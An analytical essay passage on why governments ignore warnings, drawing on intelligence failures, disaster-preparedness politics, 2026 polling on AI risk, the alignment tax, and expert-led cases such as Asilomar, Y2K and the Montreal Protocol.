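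The signal was also weaker than this sequence of warnings suggests. CIA analysts treated Korea as one front among many in a worldwide struggle, so their reports on it did not stand out. Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025) adds that American codebreakers did no sustained monitoring of North Korea's communications before June 1950 because it was too low a priority. Because officials thought Korea unimportant, they collected little of the evidence that might have changed their minds.

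By autumn, American-led forces under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. This time the evidence of a coming attack, by China, was much stronger.

| Date in 1950 | What the Americans heard | What officials concluded |
|---|---|---|
| September | China told the Indian ambassador it would never let American forces reach its territory | Acheson told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness" |
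| 15 October | A South Korean irregular force reported Chinese troops entering Korea | MacArthur told Truman there was little chance of a large-scale intervention |
| 20 October | Reports put 400,000 Chinese troops near the border | The CIA suggested that Chinese troops in Korea were there to protect power stations |
| 30 October | Captured Chinese soldiers said that several Chinese divisions were in Korea | MacArthur's intelligence chief interviewed 16 prisoners and called them "stragglers" |
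| Mid-November | MacArthur's command had identified 12 Chinese divisions in Korea | An official estimate of 24 November found no sign of a coming offensive |

A major Chinese offensive began on the day of that estimate. Officials had kept finding new explanations that let them keep their old conclusion. They were right to believe, as the CIA judged on 12 October, that Moscow did not want a wider war. Stalin had just asked Mao to avoid a large offensive against American troops, but China's leaders decided on 13 October to intervene anyway.

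Not everyone accepts this harsh verdict. In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject until 1952, called Rose's article unbalanced and unfair to the analysts of the time. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) found that officials who doubted China would intervene still grew more worried as the signals accumulated. If so, the warnings affected their beliefs, but not enough to stop the advance.

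### Pearl Harbor and Midway

In a 2013 book, Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the American navy was waiting for the Japanese. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl concluded that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the main difference was that commanders before Midway were willing to believe it.

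The Americans had imagined an attack on Pearl Harbor. An air raid on the base had been a standard scenario in the navy's annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of one. But commanders could learn from the exercises only that such an attack was possible, not when it would come.

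Before Midway, the codebreakers could say much more. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how they worked out that the Japanese navy's next target, "AF", was Midway, although they could read only a small part of its messages. To check, the Americans had Midway send an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water, then intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) emphasises a personal relationship, in which one analyst convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, to trust his analysis.

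The intelligence before Midway was also better than before Pearl Harbor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of receptivity. A second review in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that Dahl himself blames Pearl Harbor partly on a lack of precise tactical intelligence, and thinks prevention requires both a precise warning and a leader willing to use it. A precise warning is also easier to believe, so the effects of precision and receptivity are hard to separate.

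Nimitz had strong incentives to listen too. His predecessor had lost his command because of Pearl Harbor. Safford (2020), in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, records the argument for preparing. If the navy prepared and the attack never came, it might "look silly", but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the attack came and the navy wasn't ready, there would be another Pearl Harbor and no excuse for it.

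Even a receptive leader may have no good way to respond. A reviewer for Air University Press complains that Dahl doesn't explain what American leaders could have done to prevent the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even if they had paid more attention to the intelligence. In a more recent example from *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), American intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in great detail, and the Biden administration believed it, but the invasion went ahead.

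### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 200 hostages. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning. Junior analysts and border sentries had repeatedly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Shortly before it happened, a sergeant known publicly as V emailed senior intelligence officers that Hamas had already practised its plan and that it was time "to warn the nation". A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

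Israeli political and military leaders assumed that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and see its economy grow a little, and that it couldn't mount a large attack. They considered Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent, and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Hanauer and Connell also found that intelligence reports did not circulate widely, and that a rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from female sentries and analysts.

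Ikani identifies three steps between a danger and a response: someone must analyse the threat, the warning must reach decision makers, and they must be willing to consider it. In Israel, some of the analysis was excellent, but the other two steps failed.

This case shows that a government can fail even when some of its staff have the facts. However, it is weak evidence against Finnveden's view that ignorance is the main danger, because Israel's leaders did not believe an attack was coming. Their disbelief was a failure of societal epistemics, as was Washington's in June 1950. Showing that knowledge isn't enough requires a case in which leaders believed a warning and still did too little.

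### When ignoring a warning is in a leader's interest

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while doing without it costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if pL is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, acting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. If C is 1 and L is 20, society should act whenever the probability is above 5%. But suppose the decision belongs to a leader who would bear the whole cost of acting and be blamed for only a tenth of the loss, perhaps because the disaster might come after the leader has left office or because many others would share the blame. For this leader L is only 2, so acting is worthwhile only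 above 50%. If the probability is between 5% and 50%, the leader can understand the risk perfectly and still do nothing.

| Who decides | Acts if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Someone who bears the full cost and the full loss | 5% |
| A leader who takes the blame for half the loss | 10% |
| A leader who takes the blame for a tenth of the loss | 50% |
| The same leader, if a false alarm would cost another 1 in embarrassment | 67% |
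| The same leader, if the precaution would prevent only half the loss | Never |

Nimitz was near the top of this table, since preparing for Midway had fairly few drawbacks and he could expect most of the blame for a second surprise. Israeli leaders had a harder choice before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Ikani writes that they received warning but hesitated to mobilise, because it would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Mobilising could therefore have raised the probability of the loss it was meant to prevent.

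Better information can still help when incentives are poor. Suppose the leader in the third row ignores every warning of a 30% risk, so society loses an average of 6 per warning. If a better method then shows that a quarter of these cases carry a 90% risk and the rest carry only 10%, the leader will take precautions in the 90% cases, which account for three-quarters of the disasters. Society's average loss will fall to 1.75, including the cost of the precautions. Giving the leader society's incentives instead would cut the average loss to 1, even without better forecasts.

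### Do voters reward preparation?

Leaders may have little electoral incentive to prepare for disasters, because voters seem to reward relief but not preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in a county. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

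Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar if governments had already funded the most urgent ones. Still, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times as much.

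Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found that voters do care about prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even when it meant giving up something else. They preferred prevention to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who supported it. Survey respondents may overstate such support, but in real votes, ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

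Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not reward preparedness because they don't hear about it. Relief gets coverage because the disaster is already in the news, but few reporters cover preparations such as a new drainage channel. Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

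Healy and Malhotra's explanation is different: they suggest that people prefer money paid to them personally to spending that benefits everyone. They found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. But a payment is also easy to notice, so a lack of information could also explain this result. If Gilens and colleagues are right, poor societal epistemics partly cause the leader's poor incentives. Voters who knew what a government had done to prepare could reward it, and politicians who knew this would have more reason to prepare.

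That remedy is less promising when the victims live abroad and can't vote. *Warning Without Response*, a 2025 New York University essay by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, argues that systems for predicting armed conflict rarely lead to timely political action. It attributes this to poorly aligned incentives, a low tolerance for risk and the lack of clear thresholds for action, among other things. Governments and donors tend to ask for more data and certainty, and to wait until the consequences of doing nothing are impossible to ignore. The essay cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict.

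Monnier and colleagues say weak evidence isn't the problem, but they also write that warning systems often miss the underlying causes of violence and often issue warnings when a crisis is already imminent. Better evidence would presumably help with both. Some places lack the staff or equipment to respond quickly, however good the warning.

Some governments would rather not be warned. In *Systemic Disconnects*, Wulf and Debiel (2010) studied why regional organisations such as the African Union make little use of early warning. They concluded that political interest was probably the most important structural problem, and that some governments deliberately keep these organisations weak at giving warnings.

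### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

After a disaster, investigators know which reports to look for, and the reports they find seem clearer than they did at the time. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. The 1994 Rwandan genocide is a standard example of a disaster that the world was warned about and ignored. Human Rights Watch describes earlier warnings from a bishop, human rights activists, an intelligence analyst and a military officer, who all said that many people would die unless outsiders acted.

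*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and challenges the usual practice of blaming leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will. Dahl, who has himself emphasised receptivity, wrote of the book that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they later seem. In *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019), Meyer asks whether earlier researchers exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe.

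*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) distinguishes signs of danger from warnings. Troops massing at a border are a sign, which becomes a warning only when someone tells a decision maker what the troops are likely to do. By this standard, some celebrated warnings were poor. The CIA acknowledges that its reports on Korea gave no date, time or place for an invasion, and the 2023 statement on AI and extinction did not say when or how the danger might arrive. Other warnings come too late. Ikani notes that when the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December, an effective defence may no longer have been possible.

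Meyer and colleagues' objection partly restores the case for better information. If leaders ignored warnings that were vague, late or from sources they had no reason to trust, then clearer and earlier warnings from trusted people might have worked. Meyer and Otto advise people who give warnings to get to know the officials concerned, and to adapt the content and timing to them. Those who can't credibly say what to do should concentrate on accurate reporting and protect their reputation. The objection is a good defence of officials who did not foresee the North Korean invasion in June 1950, but a poor one of those who still doubted a Chinese offensive in late November, when 12 Chinese divisions were already in Korea.

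False alarms make it harder still to judge leaders fairly. Suppose a government receives 200 equally alarming warnings a year and two of them come true. Each warning has a 1% chance of coming true, well below the 5% at which society should act in the earlier example. Acting on all of them would cost 200 and prevent losses of 40, so the government is right to ignore them. Yet after each of the two disasters, an inquiry would find a clear warning that was ignored. The inquiry would also have to count the 198 false alarms to know whether the leaders were foolish to ignore it.

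A sensible government will raise many false alarms. If it acts whenever the risk is 10%, nine out of ten of its precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. They are still worth taking at a cost of 1 each, because ten of them cost 10 and prevent a loss of 20. But the public sees nine wasted efforts for every disaster averted, and may trust the tenth warning less. Ikani describes such a loss of trust before the invasion of Ukraine, when France and Germany doubted American warnings partly because American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq two decades earlier.

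The historical record also leaves out many successes. If a country mobilises and its enemy then calls off an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Ikani adds that intelligence successes are much less visible than failures and often stay classified. Researchers therefore study disasters far more than averted ones, which makes governments look worse at responding to warnings than they are, though nobody knows by how much. A fairer test would start with a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, then check which ones leaders acted on and which came true.

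## Does public attention to AI risk last long enough to change policy?

A leader with little to gain from heeding a warning may still heed it if voters insist. But voters have to keep insisting until a law is passed and a body is set up to enforce it, which took more than three years for the European Union's AI Act. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for very long. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

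| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Pre-problem | The problem is already serious, but it alarms only some experts and interest groups |
| 2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution |
| 3. Realising the cost | People learn that a solution needs money and sacrifice, and that many people benefit from the problem |
| 4. Gradual decline | People get discouraged, avoid the subject or grow bored, and a newer issue takes its place |
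| 5. Post-problem | Interest revives only now and then, but institutions created in the second stage usually survive |

In this account, people lose interest partly because they learn more about the problem, especially what they would have to give up to solve it, and not because they forget the facts. Better public knowledge could therefore weaken the demand for action as well as create it.

Downs thought an issue was likely to fade if most people suffered from it much less than some minority did. AI takeover fits this condition oddly, since it would hurt everyone but has so far hurt nobody. Daily life therefore offers even fewer reminders of it than of poverty or bad schools. His next condition was that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, which describes AI very well. The last was that the problem is dull or has become so. AI fits this one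 badly, since a more capable model comes out every few months and some do alarming things.

How often frightening AI incidents happen could matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose 8% of voters call AI the country's biggest problem after one incident, and the share then halves every six months. Three years later it will be about 0.1%. But if a similar incident adds another 8 points every six months, the share will settle into a range between 8% and 16%. In this example, a law that takes three years to pass would need repeated incidents to keep voters concerned.

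### What a short burst of attention can leave behind

Public attention doesn't have to last long to change policy if a proposal is ready when attention arrives. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. When the streams come together, a policy window opens, and people with a proposal ready try to get it adopted before the window closes. Advocates who accept this account will spend the years of low attention drafting laws and finding allies.

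Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy tends to stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, companies and experts controls policy on a subject, helped by the policy's favourable public image. If critics damage that image, other committees, courts and state governments get involved, which attracts more attention and critics.

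Nuclear power was one of their main examples. Post-war enthusiasm led the United States to create an Atomic Energy Commission that both promoted and regulated the industry. After years of growing criticism, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body. A burst of attention can therefore create lasting institutions that either protect an industry or restrain it. The same could happen with AI, which attracts enthusiasm and alarm at the same time.

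*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's claim that institutions outlast attention. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and compared the dates with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They found that these changes peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the 12 policy areas they could compare, in the next decade in four, and earlier in one. Activity was on average 66% higher after an area's peak decade than before it.

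The average covers very different cases. Based on the counts in the study's table, defence organisations changed about 1.9 times a year before that area's peak decade and 4.6 times a year after it, but in transport the rate fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. Creating or reorganising an agency doesn't show that the agency achieved anything. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that governments respond to public concern and that some of the response lasts after concern falls.

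Downs expected public interest in the environment, his own example, to fade slowly, partly because pollution threatens nearly everyone and people can blame it on a few wealthy companies. Both are also true of AI risk. A later review of a decade of polls, published in the magazine Resources, found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. By then the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, had its own staff, budget and legal powers, and no longer needed daily public attention.

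The first wave of attention to AI also had a lasting effect, though a much smaller one. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both survived the later change of mood, but in 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Peters and Hogwood would call the American case a succession, in which a new organisation replaces an old one and may have different aims. The institutes relied on companies' cooperation and had no power to stop them from releasing a model.

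### Does one worry crowd out another?

Some psychologists believe that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. If so, a war or a recession could end concern about AI even if nothing about AI had changed.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. The respondents even rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues later found that people who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate. Weber is the psychologist best known for applying the finite pool of worry to climate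 change. They did find signs of a finite pool of attention, because people talked less about climate change while the pandemic dominated the news.

These results suggest that a new crisis would not change most people's opinion of AI but would push the subject out of the news. That could be enough to stop a law. Polls that ask for the single most important problem create a finite pool by design, since one issue can gain only if others lose. A legislature with a crowded calendar has a similar limit.

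### What the polls have measured since 2023

Polls about AI risk measure either agreement, which is whether people say AI is dangerous when asked, or salience, which is whether they rank it among the most important problems. Suppose 64% of a district's 300,000 voters think AI is developing too fast. If only one in a hundred of those would change their vote over it, the issue affects 1,920 votes. A datacentre that brings work to 3,000 voters might matter more to the district's representative.

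Many Americans already saw AI as a risk in 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% thought it could threaten civilisation. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. Concern therefore didn't collapse after the first wave of news, as one would expect it to in Downs's fourth stage. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026. The polls asked different questions, but the share who see AI as a risk appears to have grown only a little in three years.

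The national figures conceal a growing political divide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had heard three more years of warnings, but only liberals had become more worried. This suggests that warnings alone may not produce a consensus, and it resembles the divide Kahan found over climate change.

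AI's salience has remained much lower. In May 2026, Shepard's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) reported that economic problems topped the list of national worries. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that voters' top priorities just before the November midterms were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI was not in the top three even after the most intense seven weeks of publicity AI risk had ever had.

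### The surge of September 2026

That publicity began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that X displayed the post 104 million times within a day, though this doesn't measure how many people read it. Four days later, Amodei called for a slowdown.

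The polls that followed showed broad unease:

- 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 people in late September. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.
- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked what companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.
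- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

It is harder to tell how much the surge changed people's minds. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain. But in the Quinnipiac survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings may have made people more worried about catastrophe without changing what they expected from the AI they use, or they may mostly have drawn attention to a fear that many people already had.

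In the midterms, AI mattered most where voters could see it. Datacentres featured in several major races, and voters rejected nearly all those on the ballot. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had already found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a datacentre in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI more generally. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A party that took up the issue might therefore win some voters, but few were basing their vote on it.

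The boldest federal proposal to come out of that month was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the magazine *Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), raised the kind of objection about costs that Downs placed in his third stage. By early December the bill had not become law. Sanders was still calling for a ban in a Senate speech, where he described AI as a national emergency. Casar had named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

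Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one after 3 January 2027. In Kingdon's terms, officials had noticed the problem by autumn and several proposals were available, but the political conditions were not favorable. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may help, because their voters are more worried than Republican voters, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

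### What officials weigh against a slowdown

Officials who resist an AI slowdown usually say they have other interests to protect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China will gain an advantage. The survey it covers also asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI.

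| Goal | Adults who call it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | About 80% |
| Protect American workers | About 80% |
| Minimise environmental harm | Most |
| Grow the economy | Most |
| Promote technological innovation | About half |
| Compete with China | Slightly under half |

The president's main reason for not slowing down, a lead over China, is thus the goal that the public ranks lowest. It could still be a good reason, since a lead may matter whether or not voters think about it, but he is not simply following public opinion. People also rated each goal separately, so someone can call both growth and human control very important without facing the hard part of making policy, which is deciding which one to give up.

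Fear of job losses may help the case for a slowdown more than it hurts it. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. These workers have an immediate, personal reason to want slower development, which Downs thought most issues lacked. But a government could satisfy many of them with retraining or income support without slowing the AI race. Fear of misuse could divert attention in the same way. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

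Economic growth is the more serious obstacle. In that survey, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but the question didn't mention what a slowdown might do to wages, pensions or share prices. Support could shrink once opponents put figures on those costs, and in Downs's account this is when the public begins to lose interest.

### Is this a fading cycle or a lasting change?

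In December 2026, the record best fits Downs's second stage, with signs of the third. A dramatic event has alarmed the public, but the euphoria is missing, since many people trust neither party to handle AI. Officials and industry are already discussing what a slowdown would cost. Three months is too short to detect the fourth stage.

This may be a second cycle. The first began in 2023 with the pause letter and the extinction statement, and by early 2025 governments were talking more about competitiveness than about safety. Downs expected old issues to revive occasionally, and to get more attention than problems the public had never discovered. Public concern about AI held steady between the two surges, so campaigners in 2026 didn't have to start from nothing.

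Later evidence could show which way things are going:

| What to look at | A fading cycle | A lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Salience in autumn 2027 | Back to its level before the surge | Well above that level, even without a recent incident |
| Statutes | Bills expire, or a law sets only voluntary goals | A law sets limits, deadlines and penalties |
| Agencies | A task force or advisory body reports and disbands | A permanent body can inspect companies and halt a release |
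| Budgets | One payment during the alarm | Yearly funding that survives a change of government |

Salience is the least important of these. If Congress created a regulator with real powers and steady funding, public interest could fall a long way without undoing the change, as it did with the environment. High salience in 2027 with no statute would be worse, because even sustained attention would have failed to move the government. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to slow AI development, and the White House accord was voluntary.

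The speed of the response matters as well as its permanence. Peters and Hogwood counted a government as responsive if it acted in the same decade as the public's concern or in the next one. By that standard, an American AI regulator founded in 2035 would count as a response to public concern in the 2020s, even though Amodei thinks AI agents might be able to take over the internet in 2027.

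## Can a small group of experts secure safety while the public is confused?

Even if public pressure takes years to produce a law, the people who build AI might make it safe without one. Most airline passengers can't explain what keeps a plane in the air, but they fly safely because engineers, pilots and inspectors understand it. The argument that AI safety doesn't require public understanding is similar. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and if researchers find an inexpensive way to align those systems, the companies can adopt it without pressure from voters.

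### How much does safety cost the people who build AI?

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make an AI system safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

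In an invented example, two developers are each about to release a system. Each unaligned system causes an expected loss of 6 to each developer and 600 to everyone else. Aligning a system removes the losses it would cause, but costs its developer a tax, T. If only one developer pays the tax, it also loses business worth 2T to its rival.

Whatever the rival does, paying costs a developer 3T and saves it 6, so it will pay without an agreement if T is below 2. If both pay, neither loses business and each saves 12, so both prefer this to neither paying if T is below 12. Society as a whole gains from alignment as long as T is below 612.

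| Tax on each developer | What the developers do if left alone | What would make them align their systems |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Both align | Nothing more than their own knowledge of the danger |
| 2 to 12 | Neither aligns, though both would prefer that both did | An agreement that they can enforce |
| 12 to 612 | Neither aligns, and neither wants an agreement | Pressure from outside, such as a law |

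So coordination is needed only when the tax is high. But even when the tax is low, the developers themselves must understand the danger. If they thought the danger was a tenth of its true size, they would accept only a tax below 0.2.

According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes getting developers to bear the alignment tax, through persuasion or coordination, from reducing it. Researchers can reduce it without the public's help, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align.

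Estimates of the tax vary widely. Some alignment methods have brought benefits that outweighed it. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size without that training. But a method that makes a chatbot more helpful may not work on a system far more capable than its makers. If, as Lifland thinks, making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, the tax would be more than any company would accept alone.

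### What gives experts their influence?

Political scientists call a group of experts who shape policy an epistemic community. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

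In Haas's account, such groups gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what its interests are, so it asks experts, and their interpretation shapes what it wants. If some of these experts then get posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last.

Haas accepts that power limits this influence. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the issue, studied the economists who planned the post-war economy, and his case suggested that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and studied one case at a time. That makes it hard to know how often expert groups fail.

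### Asilomar: biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, and the people who understood this danger were largely those who could have caused it.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes how a group around the biochemist Paul Berg agreed in April 1974 to ask all researchers to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters, to discuss how to continue the work safely. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on their discussions. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that EMBO,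 a European organisation of molecular biologists, also helped to produce guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

The biologists acted before most of the public had heard of the subject, but their circumstances made it easy. They gave up some experiments for less than a year, and nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. They also had more than goodwill to rely on. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH funded the vast majority of these projects and could withhold its money.

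The public also influenced the scientists without taking part. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that researchers feared a public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". That fear gave them a reason to regulate themselves before someone else did.

Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can hold back when they give up little by doing so, but it can't show whether they would have contained a serious hazard.

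### The year-2000 repair: an expensive job that paid for itself

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers understood the fault, and a few had warned about it since the 1970s. Much of the public was confused. Some people stockpiled food or expected aircraft to fall from the sky, and others thought the danger was a hoax. Meanwhile, by common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the fault.

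Few serious failures followed. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, so it gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The repair was expensive, but a bank whose computers failed would have suffered much of the damage itself, and a bank that fixed its computers had little reason to fear losing customers to one that didn't. In the terms of the example above, the tax was low compared with each organisation's own expected loss. Everyone also knew the deadline, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers have no comparable way to test how a much more capable system will behave.

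Governments also had a part in fixing the Y2K bug. In 1998 the US Congress gave legal protection to companies that shared information about it, and the financial regulator pressed listed companies to disclose their preparations. Some countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few failures, so critics think much of the money was wasted. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs to software that everyone used. Whether or not all the spending was needed, the experts got the work done while the public was confused.

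### The Montreal Protocol: expertise, public alarm and a producer with a substitute

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments phased them out almost entirely, and the ozone layer is recovering.

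Haas counts ozone among the cases in which experts both framed the problem and identified specific policies. The experts were essential because ordinary people can't see ozone disappearing. But American and European governments had access to the same science and acted differently. Many American consumers gave up CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Europeans were less alarmed, and Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted strict limits for most of the negotiations. Public concern and producers' interests explain this difference better than expertise does.

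DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had spent years disputing the need for controls, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. Customers had little reason to buy these while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, so limits would create a market for them. Evidence seems to have mattered as well, since DuPont announced a complete phase-out in March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere.

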